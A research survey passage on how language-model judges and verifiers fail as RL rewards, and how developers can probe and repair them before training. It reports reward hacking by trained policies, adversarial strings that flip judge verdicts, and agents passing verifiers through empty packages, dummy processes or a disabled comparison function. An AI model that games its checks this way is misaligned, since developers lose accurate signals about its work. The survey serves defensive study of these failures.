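In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied judging on school arithmetic problems with known answers that the judge never saw. Qwen3-4B served as both the main policy and the judge. Zhou made the policy answer in a terse format that left little room for reasoning, which held its accuracy to about 21%.

Out of every 100 answers, then, about 21 were correct and 79 were wrong. Before any training, the judge accepted 20 of the correct ones and 51 of the wrong ones, and so reported a pass rate of 72%. In general, for a policy with accuracy a,

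pass rate = a × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted).

The judge can overstate a policy's accuracy, a, by at most 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. The more often the policy is wrong, the more room there is to exploit the judge.

Zhou then trained the model on its own verdicts. It wrote four answers to each question, judged them, and learned to prefer the accepted answers to the rejected ones. After two rounds the pass rate had risen to 94%, but accuracy was still 20%. The judge now accepted 91% of the wrong answers, up from 65%. The wrong answers that passed had become shorter on average, so padding and decoration don't explain the increase. They were tidy but had arithmetic mistakes. When Zhou used the same data and training method but rewarded exact matches with the right answer, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed.

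The judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so it could have caught these mistakes. Zhou first told it to recompute the answer independently and reject the candidate if it was unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% of them when Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing, with the candidate visible throughout.

A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match can pass a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. It makes mistakes about 7% of the time, so it can't pass wrong answers more often than that. The first attempt's rate of 71.9% therefore means that the candidate was influencing the supposed recalculation. Zhou calls this *anchoring*. It probably arises because a language model predicts each word from the text before it, so a worked answer in the prompt makes the same steps and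 result more likely in the judge's own reasoning.

Other judges had much the same weakness, even though the policy had never trained against them. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model, and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen model more than three times the policy's size. A panel that passed an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it passed an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training, over three runs.

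*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap in judges' errors in rubric grading. On 83 criteria that a judge named Jev had confidently graded wrong, the median grade of three language-model judges matched Jev's wrong grade every time. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent votes. A second judge's agreement that a notice period is right is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

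Selection alone can produce the same inflation. In another of Zhou's experiments, a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, judged them without running them, and submitted one it had accepted. As the number of programs per problem rose from one to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of submitted programs that passed their tests went from 27% to 29%.

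Zhou's largest figures come from a policy that the answer format had made artificially weak. With normal reasoning, the same kind of policy got 76% to 88% of its answers right, and the gap shrank to between 9 and 13 points. On a set of factual questions where the policy was right 89% of the time, the judge slightly understated its accuracy. In a replication with a Gemma policy, three of five training runs showed the inflation. All the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Still, developers use reinforcement learning mostly on tasks that a policy often gets wrong, where the bound leaves room for exploitation.

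### Fluent steps and valid steps

One way to try to catch bad arithmetic is to grade each step of the reasoning. *Process reward models* are networks trained to do this, usually in mathematics, and a script combines the step scores into one reward. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested open process reward models from two developers, Skywork and Qwen. The Skywork reward was the score of the last step, which estimates the chance that the solution will succeed. The Qwen reward was the lowest score of any step, because that model is trained to find the first error.

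They first changed existing solutions without any search. Rewording a solution moved its average score by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is what a designer would want. But when they paired a solution with an unrelated question, so that it answered nothing anyone had asked, the average score dropped by only 0.32 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. Inserting an unfounded assumption cost 0.78 with Qwen and just 0.15 with Skywork. (The paper's commentary describes Skywork as the better of the two at noticing a mismatched question, which is hard to square with these averages, so it is unclear which model has which weakness.)

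Next they trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on problems from a difficult mathematics competition, using GRPO and only the process reward. The reward from a small Skywork model rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the policy's solutions to a later year's problems without changing the mathematics. On these problems, the average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy and 0.641 for the trained one, but rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered its average to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% survived rewording, but the accuracy figures suggest that it came mostly from wrong mathematics that the reward model scored highly.

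This result also shows why a test on ordinary text can mislead. Rewording made almost no difference in the first test, where nobody had optimized the solutions, but it made a large difference once training had searched for phrasings that the reward model scored highly.

The Qwen reward failed in a simpler way. Within 100 steps it reached its maximum, accuracy fell to zero, and the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a model that scores by checking for errors gives it full marks. It is also nearly identical to one of the ten strings that Zhao and colleagues tried on very different judges. Yet the same Qwen model had resisted a direct attack. When Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise the score of flawed solutions, the small Skywork model's average rose from 0.24 to 0.95, but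 the Qwen model's score fell.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such models detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. That is a little too strong for the Qwen model, which gave scores 0.85 lower on average when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. The training runs also gave the policy little chance to earn the reward with correct solutions, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve hardly any of these problems. Still, the runs show that neither reward distinguished the policy's failures from its successes.

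### Criteria met only in part

Judges also misgrade individual rubric criteria in recognizable ways. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from their training runs in which the judge gave credit on a criterion and all three members of the reference panel refused it. For each case, a language model compared the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the judge wrongly gave credit, and a second model sorted these sentences into types. The examples below apply these types to the contract summary.

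| Error | Example of a summary that gets undeserved credit | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One of several required elements is missing | Says that either side may end the contract, but not on how much notice | 33% |
| A required list is incomplete | Names two of the three payment dates | 3% |
| The judge infers a claim the answer never makes | Sends the reader to clause 14.2 without giving the figure | 18% |
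| A required reason or qualification is missing | Gives 90 days but omits a condition on how to give notice | 17% |
| The answer substitutes a related concept | Gives the deadline for payment as the notice period | 8% |
| The answer is only on the right topic | Says that the contract "contains termination provisions" | 21% |

In all six, the text resembles what the criterion asks for, and the judge doesn't check the part that determines whether the criterion is met. When a criterion has several parts, the unchecked one may well be the figure the user depends on. The study used two judges, gpt-4o-mini and the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B. gpt-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges, and it stayed the same during training even as gpt-4o-mini's errors multiplied. This suggests that a better judge makes fewer errors of the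 same kinds, but the evidence is only suggestive because language models sorted the errors and could only choose from a short list of types.

Some undeserved credit comes from the grading instructions rather than the judge. The prompt in this study told every judge to return "false" if any part of a criterion was unmet, with one exception. If a criterion introduced items with "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer did not need to contain all of them. This is sensible for lists of examples, but "including" can also introduce a requirement. If the contract rubric contains the criterion "States the termination terms, including the notice period", a summary that omits the notice period can pass. The reference panel used the same prompt, so it could also pass the summary, and comparing the judge with the panel would then show no error.

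### How often judges err, and in which direction

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared several candidate judges besides gpt-4o-mini with the panel's majority vote on answers from an untrained policy. The figures are shares of all criterion judgements.

| Judge | Medical: undeserved credit | Medical: credit wrongly withheld | Science: undeserved credit | Science: credit wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
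| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All four judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit, and the least accurate judge had the most extreme imbalance. These error rates are shares of all judgements, so they understate how often judges accept unmet criteria. If half of the science criteria were unmet, gpt-4o-mini accepted about 40% of those.

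Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the panel's members with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers, using a score that weights passes and failures equally. The members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, and GPT-OSS-120B, the judge they were meant to check, scored 80. They were therefore about as close to the experts as the judge was. A figure such as "92% agreement" measures agreement with other language models, which may share some of the judge's errors.

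Gupta and Joshi find the same bias towards acceptance in judges that compare mathematical answers with a reference. One judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a standard set of problems. A rule-based program produced no false positives on the same problems. It produced 10.4% false negatives, mostly because such programs reject correct answers in an unexpected format. One trained reward model was an exception to this bias, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

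For search, the type of error a judge makes matters more than the total number of errors. Accepting a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one, because the search can find the same bad answer again. When a good answer is rejected, the policy can usually produce another.

Error rates also depend heavily on which cases are tested. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 18 judges on rubric items that had caused disagreement. On the harder half of these, balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, so the worst judge barely beat chance. Peng and colleagues tested a different set of 18 judges on research reports, and most scored close to 90%. The lower figures may be the better guide to how judges perform under search, because search also tends to end up at cases where judges are least reliable. Error rates depend on which model wrote the answers, too. In another study from Gupta and Joshi's survey,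 a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### Errors that an average conceals

In the contract example, the judge graded four summaries on four criteria and made one mistake in 16 judgements. Its 94% agreement with the correct grades was about as good as that of the best judges in the table above. But the mistake was on the criterion that mattered most, whether the summary gave the right notice period. Two summaries failed that criterion and the judge passed one of them, so it missed half of the failures.

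The general relation is simple. Suppose a rubric has K criteria and the judge makes mistakes only on the load-bearing one. Let f be the share of answers that fail this criterion, and e the share of those failures that the judge passes. Then

agreement = 1 − f × e / K.

If a judge never notices a wrong notice period (e = 1) and a policy gets the period wrong in 10% of its summaries, agreement is 97.5% with four criteria and 99.5% with 20. If training then taught the policy to give the wrong period every time, agreement with 20 criteria would still be 95%, although every summary would be worthless. A second judge might have the same 97.5% agreement because it sometimes misjudges clarity. A designer could use that judge with little risk, but average agreement doesn't distinguish it from the first.

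Published overall scores hide differences of this kind. In tests by Peng and colleagues on research reports, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same overall, at 91.5% and 91.4%. But GLM-5.1 was better on logic (90.2% against 86.4%), while GPT-5.4 was better on dates and numbers (93.3% against 91.0%). GPT-5.4 would therefore be the better choice for the contract summary, where getting a number right matters most, and GLM-5.1 would be better for checking an argument. Among judges of coding agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% overall but 72.1% on criteria about tool use.

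A designer needs to know the judge's false-positive rate, e, which is the share of answers failing the most important criterion that the judge wrongly passes on it. An ordinary sample gives a poor estimate of e because it contains too few failing answers. If 10% of summaries have the wrong notice period, a sample of 200 contains about 20 of them, and a judge that catches all 20 could still have a false-positive rate as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound). A useful estimate requires a few hundred summaries with wrong notice periods, and someone would have to write most of them deliberately.

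## Testing a judge by search before training

Before training against a judge, a developer can search for wrong summaries that the judge scores highly. This tests how high a wrong summary can score under a search for high scores, which is what selection and training do. A few hundred summaries with deliberately wrong notice periods only show how often the judge passes an ordinary wrong summary. The search takes judge calls and some checking, but no training run.

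### The procedure

| Step | In the contract example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect answers known to be wrong on the load-bearing criterion | Change only the notice period in good summaries, and add wrong summaries that the policy wrote itself | The source of each answer and the error in it |
| 2. Measure how many the judge accepts | Grade them with the same prompt, settings and script that training will use | Acceptance rate, with both counts; coverage |
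| 3. Search for wrong answers with higher scores, within a fixed budget | Keep "30 days", change anything else, and retain the changes that raise the grade | Judge calls used; best score after each call |
| 4. Confirm each find independently | Compare the notice period with clause 14.2, and grade the summary again | Share confirmed; whether the fault lies in the judge, the rubric or the script |
| 5. Repair the fault | Change the prompt, the rubric, the script or the judge | Acceptance of wrong and of correct answers, before and after |
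| 6. Repeat from step 2 | Search against the repaired judge | Judge calls needed to find the next exploit |

When a judge scores on a continuous scale, a developer can count a wrong answer as accepted if it scores at least as high as a typical correct answer to the same prompt, because a wrong answer does harm when it can outscore a right one. Summary B gives the right notice period and scores 0.6, so a worthless summary that scores 0.6 or more could displace it.

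*Coverage* is the share of answers on which the verifier reaches a verdict, rather than failing to read the answer or returning output the script can't parse. Unless coverage is measured, a verifier that can't read the test cases looks like one that correctly rejects them.

### Unit tests for a verifier

The answers from step 1 can serve as unit tests for the verifier, to be rerun whenever the judge model, the prompt or the script changes. The set also needs correct answers, because otherwise a judge that rejects everything would pass every test.

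In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) compared two verifiers on 450 hand-labelled runs of agents doing tasks on a simulated phone. The first, a language-model judge working alone, agreed with the labels on 72% of the runs, and only 53% of the runs it passed were successes. The second used a program to compare exact details, such as which email the agent had answered, and left only free text to a judge. It agreed with the labels on 98% of the runs, and 99% of the runs it passed were successes. When they used an initial version of the second verifier as a reward, however, an agent exploited it on search tasks, where a successful run contains only one action that changes anything. Labelled runs cover only the failures that agents have already produced, so each new exploit belongs in the set.

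*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests verifiers by *fuzzing*, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs to find the ones it mishandles. Ray wrote deliberately buggy verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short programs, along with a stricter version of each, and automatically generated wrong answers to test them. These included contradictory results, tool calls with wrong values, and programs that printed the expected output without computing it. The buggy verifiers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers, respectively, and the strict ones accepted none.

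Ray planted the bugs, so these rates don't show how common such bugs are. None of the verifiers was a language model, but comparing two versions also applies to judges. An answer that one version accepts and the other rejects usually points to a specific fault.

Ray also ran some of the cases through existing open-source validators. One accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it couldn't parse any of them, so its coverage was zero. In arithmetic, one validator accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers with 90% coverage, and another accepted none with 76% coverage. Neither rejected any of the 40 correct answers in the sample, but a validator that can parse fewer formats may reject correct answers elsewhere. A developer should therefore report acceptance and coverage together.

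The script needs a rule for verdicts it can't parse. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts them as failures, so a broken judge call can never pass a bad answer. This is sensible for evaluation, but in training it would penalize good answers at random, which is a reason to set such cases aside, as NVIDIA's library does with failed calls.

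### Searching for wrong answers that score higher

Ray tried two simple searches that used only the verifier's reward. Template search kept the answer templates with the highest rewards, altered them and scored them again. The other search was a small version of policy-gradient training without a language model. It stored a number for each template that set how often the search used it, and raised that number when the template earned a reward. With the buggy arithmetic verifier, both searches ended with an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% and 17% of their answers. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, the gap between reward and measured correctness was necessarily zero, because Ray used the same verifier to measure correctness.

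A third test counted the queries a search needed to find an exploit in the buggy arithmetic verifier. The search drew on a fixed pool of templates and found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all of them. Random draws would do equally well from a pool in which about three quarters of the templates are exploits, so the number of queries means little without a description of where the candidates came from.

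A longer search can also change the result. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write wrong fixes for 49 real software bugs and checked whether each project's tests accepted them. The first round of attempts found accepted wrong fixes for 9 bugs. Two more rounds, which used the logs of earlier failures, raised the count to 14, or about 29%, exposing five faulty test suites that the first round had missed.

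In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for short strings that change a language-model judge's verdict from "no" to "yes" when it compares an answer with a reference. They looked for strings that a language model might plausibly write, since training can only reinforce what the policy writes. They tested six general-purpose open models as judges on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the strings changed more than 90% of the correct "no" verdicts to "yes".

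That figure is a worst case in two respects. First, it counts a verdict as changed if any string in a large pool (936 strings in one case) changed it. The median string changed about 30% of verdicts. Second, the strings replaced the whole answer. When Li and colleagues added them to a complete but wrong solution, the average success rate was 27.5% for the most vulnerable of the six judges and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. These rates are a better guide to a policy that still tries to answer the question, although the training collapse that Zhao and colleagues described shows that a policy may stop trying.

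Testing a specialized judge only on published attack strings can make it look safer than it is. Li and colleagues gave Omni-Judge the ten strings published by Zhao and colleagues, and it accepted almost none of them. Strings found by searching against other judges changed 96% to nearly 100% of its verdicts on three datasets and 49% on the fourth. General-Verifier resisted even the new strings, which changed at most 4% of its verdicts, but a different type of string changed 32% on one mathematics dataset.

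Yet Zhao and colleagues had measured acceptance rates of up to 54% for Omni-Judge with the same ten strings. The most likely explanation is a difference in the judge prompt or in how the script parses the verdict, so step 2 uses the exact configuration planned for training.

A clean result therefore applies only to the configuration, starting answers and search budget tested. It is also subject to chance. A judge that rejects all 300 wrong summaries in a sample could still accept up to 1% of such summaries in general (the 95% upper bound), and these might include a rare kind that it always accepts.

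There is less evidence about search against graded scores. Li and colleagues tried their strings on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that grades from 1 to 5, using 100 answers that a benchmark labels as the worse of two. Without the strings, 37.7% of the answers got at least a 4, and with them an average of 80.9% did. But the worse of two answers doesn't necessarily fail an essential criterion. Li and colleagues had also found the strings on a much smaller judge that answers yes or no, so they were testing whether the strings transfer, not searching for higher grades.

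Reddy M and Karmakar used a test closer to the procedure above. They searched 32 attempts at each coding problem for the one that the judge overrated most. A developer can easily repeat this test wherever an exact check exists for a sample of the prompts.

### Confirming what the search finds

Some of the high-scoring answers that a search returns will be good answers. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to get past the verifiers of 1,860 agent tasks without doing the work. The models passed 4,848 times, but a language-model judge classified a quarter of these runs as legitimate solutions. They checked the judge's findings by hand in 49 of the tasks where it had reported cheating and found no mistakes.

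Search also finds outputs that scored high only by chance. If the judge's grades vary from call to call, the developer should have the judge regrade each output several times before counting it as an exploit.

Holding the error fixed, as in step 3, makes confirmation easier. If every summary in the search must contain "30 days", the check only has to make sure that no edit also added the right figure. Without a fixed error, developers often use a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines the *overclaim fraction* as the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and a stronger judge from another model family rejects. Like a reference panel, the stronger judge may share some of the training judge's errors.

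It also matters whether the judge or the rubric is at fault. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that a poor answer can get full reward when a generated rubric omits an essential criterion or describes it too loosely. If the contract rubric required only "a notice period", summary C would deserve its credit, and a better judge would still give it.

### Why acceptance alone mispredicts

Training can't reinforce an exploit that the policy never writes. A judge might accept a certain kind of empty answer every time and still be safe with a policy that always attempts the question. Lyu, Zhao and Qin combined the two factors in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026). They define the *exposure* of an exploit as the expected number of rewards it earns in each training step:

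exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of answers per step, p the policy's propensity for the exploit and a the judge's acceptance rate.

Lyu and colleagues used 256 answers per training step. An exploit that makes up 4% of the answers and that the judge accepts 10% of the time earns 256 × 0.04 × 0.10, or about one reward per step and about 300 over a run of 300 steps. They used this as a design threshold, the minimum when choosing judges for some of their experiments, because a policy had exploited a deliberately faulty judge after about 300 accepted answers. In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, meaning that none raised its share of the policy's test answers by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

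The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving maths problems, and the judges compared its answers with reference answers. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of non-answer, such as bare punctuation and unsupported claims to be correct. The policy by itself produced these in only 19 of 174,760 answers, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every one. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on examples of each kind, in different amounts, before training it against the judge.

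The policy learned an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the exploit it learned first was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit also had the highest acceptance in 6 of those runs and the highest propensity in 2.

In each of six further runs, the fine-tuning data contained two exploits, and the one with the higher acceptance had the lower propensity. The table shows one run from each of the three pairings.

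| Judge | Exploit | Propensity | Acceptance | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | First, at step 60 |
| | Unsupported explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Did not take hold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | First, at step 40 |
| | Opening words with no answer | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Second, at step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupported explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | First, at step 60 |
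| | Imitation of a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Did not take hold |

Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted the first exploit and the range of steps in which it would take hold, although every exploit took hold in the first half of its range. In four other runs, they simulated a repair by adding a rule that rejected one exploit outright. Exposure predicted the new winner in three of these runs, and acceptance predicted it in none. Lyu and colleagues chose these four runs because the two measures disagreed, so acceptance usually does better than this.

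The one wrong prediction involved an exploit that the judge accepted 30% of the time, but the judge also accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall. GRPO compares each answer with its group, so an exploit that passes about as often as everything else gains almost nothing. This also helps explain why exploits took hold only on hard problems, where the judges accepted about a fifth of the answers early in training. On easy problems they accepted about two thirds, and an accepted exploit got less than half the advantage that it got on hard ones. The test before training should therefore use prompts that the policy usually fails.

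Acceptance is still useful for predicting whether an exploit will take hold at all. Given one exploit that took hold and one that didn't, acceptance ranked the first higher 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict this. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, and the less accurate judge in only one run.

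Measuring propensity takes a few thousand answers from the starting policy. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 for each set of problems, about 5% of the number in a training run. If an exploit never appears in 4,000 answers, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, so its exposure is at most 0.19.

These numbers come from one small policy and one training recipe, and a longer run or a larger batch gives a rare exploit more chances. Exposure also describes only the start of training. In three of the six runs with two exploits, the second had replaced the first by step 300. In each case the judge accepted the second exploit more often than the first, which gave it an advantage once the first filled most of the group. A developer should therefore expect an exploit with high acceptance and low propensity to appear later in training, rather than dismiss it.

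### Ranking errors and their direction

Exposure covers only exploits that the developer has already listed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader measure, the *selection error*. Among pairs of answers that differ in true reward, this is how often the verifier ranks the worse answer above the better one, with a tie in the verifier's scores counting as half an error. The paper also measures the *signed gap*, the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward. It calls a verifier *optimistic* if this gap is positive and *pessimistic* if it is negative.

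The four contract summaries form five pairs that differ in true reward. The judge wrongly ranks C above both A and B, so the selection error is two in five, or 0.4. With the correct rubric grades, C would rank below A and tie with B, and the selection error would be 0.1. The signed gap is +0.3 with the judge's grades and +0.2 with the correct ones, so this verifier would be optimistic even with a perfect judge.

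Arunkumar and colleagues used access-control rules so that they could know the true reward exactly. These rules allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role. A model had to explain a decision by citing the features responsible, and a program could compute the right set for every possible request. The researchers built a grid of test explanations, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, for 60 requests. They scored each explanation with the exact verifier and with several degraded versions of it, then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each verifier. The true quality of the policy's explanations was 0.73 at the start of training.

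| Verifier used for training | Selection error before training | Verifier's own score at the end | True quality at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (two runs) | 0 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Can't tell related features apart (two runs) | 0.03 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Only checks that no needed feature is missing | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Only checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision (two runs) | 0.21 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
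| Misreads each feature 15% of the time (two runs) | 0.14 | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Only checks the decision itself | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The two verifiers that checked only for missing or insufficient features were optimistic, and the policy exploited them by citing almost every feature, which satisfies both checks. One late explanation cited eight features where three were enough. The verifiers that misread features were pessimistic. The policy found no exploit in them, but their noise limited what it could learn. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of 150 steps.

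The size of a verifier's scoring error was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. One verifier used an outdated set of rules and ended up scoring the policy more than 0.3 too low, yet the policies trained with it finished at 0.88 and 0.84, about as good as those trained on the exact reward. It mostly ranked the explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on the ranking.

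The table gives less support to pessimistic verifiers than the paper's title suggests. The policies trained with 15% and 30% misreading ended about as badly as those that learned to pad. Arunkumar and colleagues find that optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error, but only after adjusting for the many steps in which those verifiers gave every answer the same score. The more practical difference is that the noisy verifiers gave low scores during training, which would prompt a developer to investigate, while the optimistic ones gave near-perfect scores to explanations that had become worse.

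The pattern partly held up in a second implementation. Training against the verifier that checked only for sufficient features did damage in all 10 new runs, and the effect was clearly larger than chance in 7 of them. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the first set, and none of the explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounted for the difference. The measure can therefore be used to anticipate harm, but not to estimate its size.

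One verifier used a language-model judge to read the explanations. It scored the policy's first answers too high, at 0.88 against a true 0.73, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to exploit it. But on the test grid, its selection error was only 0.09 and its signed gap was slightly negative. The policy finished at 0.87, level with the exact reward. This was a single run, but it also shows that the sign of the gap depends on which answers go into the test, so a developer should include answers from the policy itself.

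### Repairing, and searching again

After a repair, the same search has to be run again, because most weak verifiers have more than one fault. Zeng and colleagues audited 1,860 tasks and found 409 (22%) that an agent could pass without doing the work. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents got past its verifier by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions. Blocking one of these routes leaves the other two open. The verifiers in this audit were programs, not language models. The agents were also told to cheat, so the 22% measures how many tasks allow cheating, not how often agents cheat without being told to.

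Lyu and colleagues saw the same thing with judges. When a rule blocked the exploit that had dominated a run, another became dominant only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had.

Zeng and colleagues automated the cycle of finding and repairing exploits. They first moved grading to a separate environment that the agent couldn't alter. GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly weak model, then searched for exploits with access to the verifier's code and, in a separate role, wrote repairs. The search resumed against each repaired version, for up to 15 rounds. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then attacked the resulting verifiers on 102 tasks. Its success rate fell from 70% to 12% when it couldn't see the verifier's code, but only from 99% to 63% when it could.

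Repeated search did better than a single repair based on many attacks. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks per task, repaired the verifier once and applied the same safeguards for legitimate solutions. Opus 5 still succeeded in 83% of attempts with the code visible. In one task, the single repair left a comparison function that an agent could disable. Repeated search found this weakness and then several others behind it, including ones that let an agent make up answers to fit the test cases or skip the tests.

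Giving the searching model the verifier's code lowered Opus 5's final success rate from 91% to 63%. The equivalent for a judge is to show the searching model the judge prompt and rubric, which gives it an advantage the policy won't normally have.

Repairs can also cause correct work to be rejected. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong fixes it had found, but the correct fix also failed 65 of the 105 tests (62%). A language-model judge that read the tests missed this and counted 10 of 11 tasks as repaired. Running every test on the correct fix first left only 3 tasks repaired, and letting the model retry after each rejected test raised that to 9. When Zeng and colleagues dropped all checks on the repairs, attacks succeeded slightly less often, but the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 91% to 71%.

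A developer who changes a judge prompt should therefore regrade correct answers as well as wrong ones. Reusing old correct answers isn't quite enough. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, the repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new one that needed an extra file. They caught the problem because they also had a model solve the task from scratch after each repair.

It helps to make one change at a time. Ray added checks to the buggy arithmetic verifier one by one. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 83% to 23%, a check for contradictions changed nothing, and stricter reading of numbers removed the rest. The contradiction check might have helped if it had come first, because each result shows only what that check added to the earlier ones.

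The search budget also limits how much a test can show about a repair. Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 had exploited 295 tasks without seeing the verifier's code, and after the repairs it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. A verifier that an attacker can still beat one time in five would survive three attempts about half the time, but a training run makes tens of thousands of attempts.

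## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge

Searching for a judge's errors before training finds ones that a policy could exploit, and a training run shows which ones it learns to exploit. In several recent experiments, researchers trained a policy on a judge's grades and checked its answers with a separate measure. The judge's grades generally kept rising, while the separate measure often rose at first, then levelled off or fell. In one experiment, the separate measure kept rising because the policy had learned to exploit it too.

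### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 scientific ones. They trained on each set twice, changing only the judge, which was gpt-4o-mini in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and both the training judge and the reference panel graded the answers.

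To see how much of the policy's recent progress was real, they looked only at criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the checkpoint before. The *exploitation rate* is

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

For example, if the judge starts to credit five equally weighted criteria and every panel member rejects two of them, the rate is 40%. With gpt-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend.

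These percentages cover only new credit, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's total credit was false. The rate also rises when the policy stops making real improvements, even if it exploits the judge no more than before. Some credit counts as new only because the policy happened to word its answer differently. The scientific run started at 63%, before the policy had learned much, so a large part of that figure probably reflects gpt-4o-mini's ordinary errors.

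In the medical run with gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the judge's reward kept rising. GPT-4.1 graded the policy on HealthBench, where its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450.

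Larger policies exploited the weak judge just as much. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Both earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, as the smaller policy's had. Each configuration was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### What the rubric left out

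The run with the stronger judge had a different problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained policy on 500 prompts. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it.

The same graders made both comparisons, so the reversal came from what they were grading. Without the rubric, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and gave it an overall grade.

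| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
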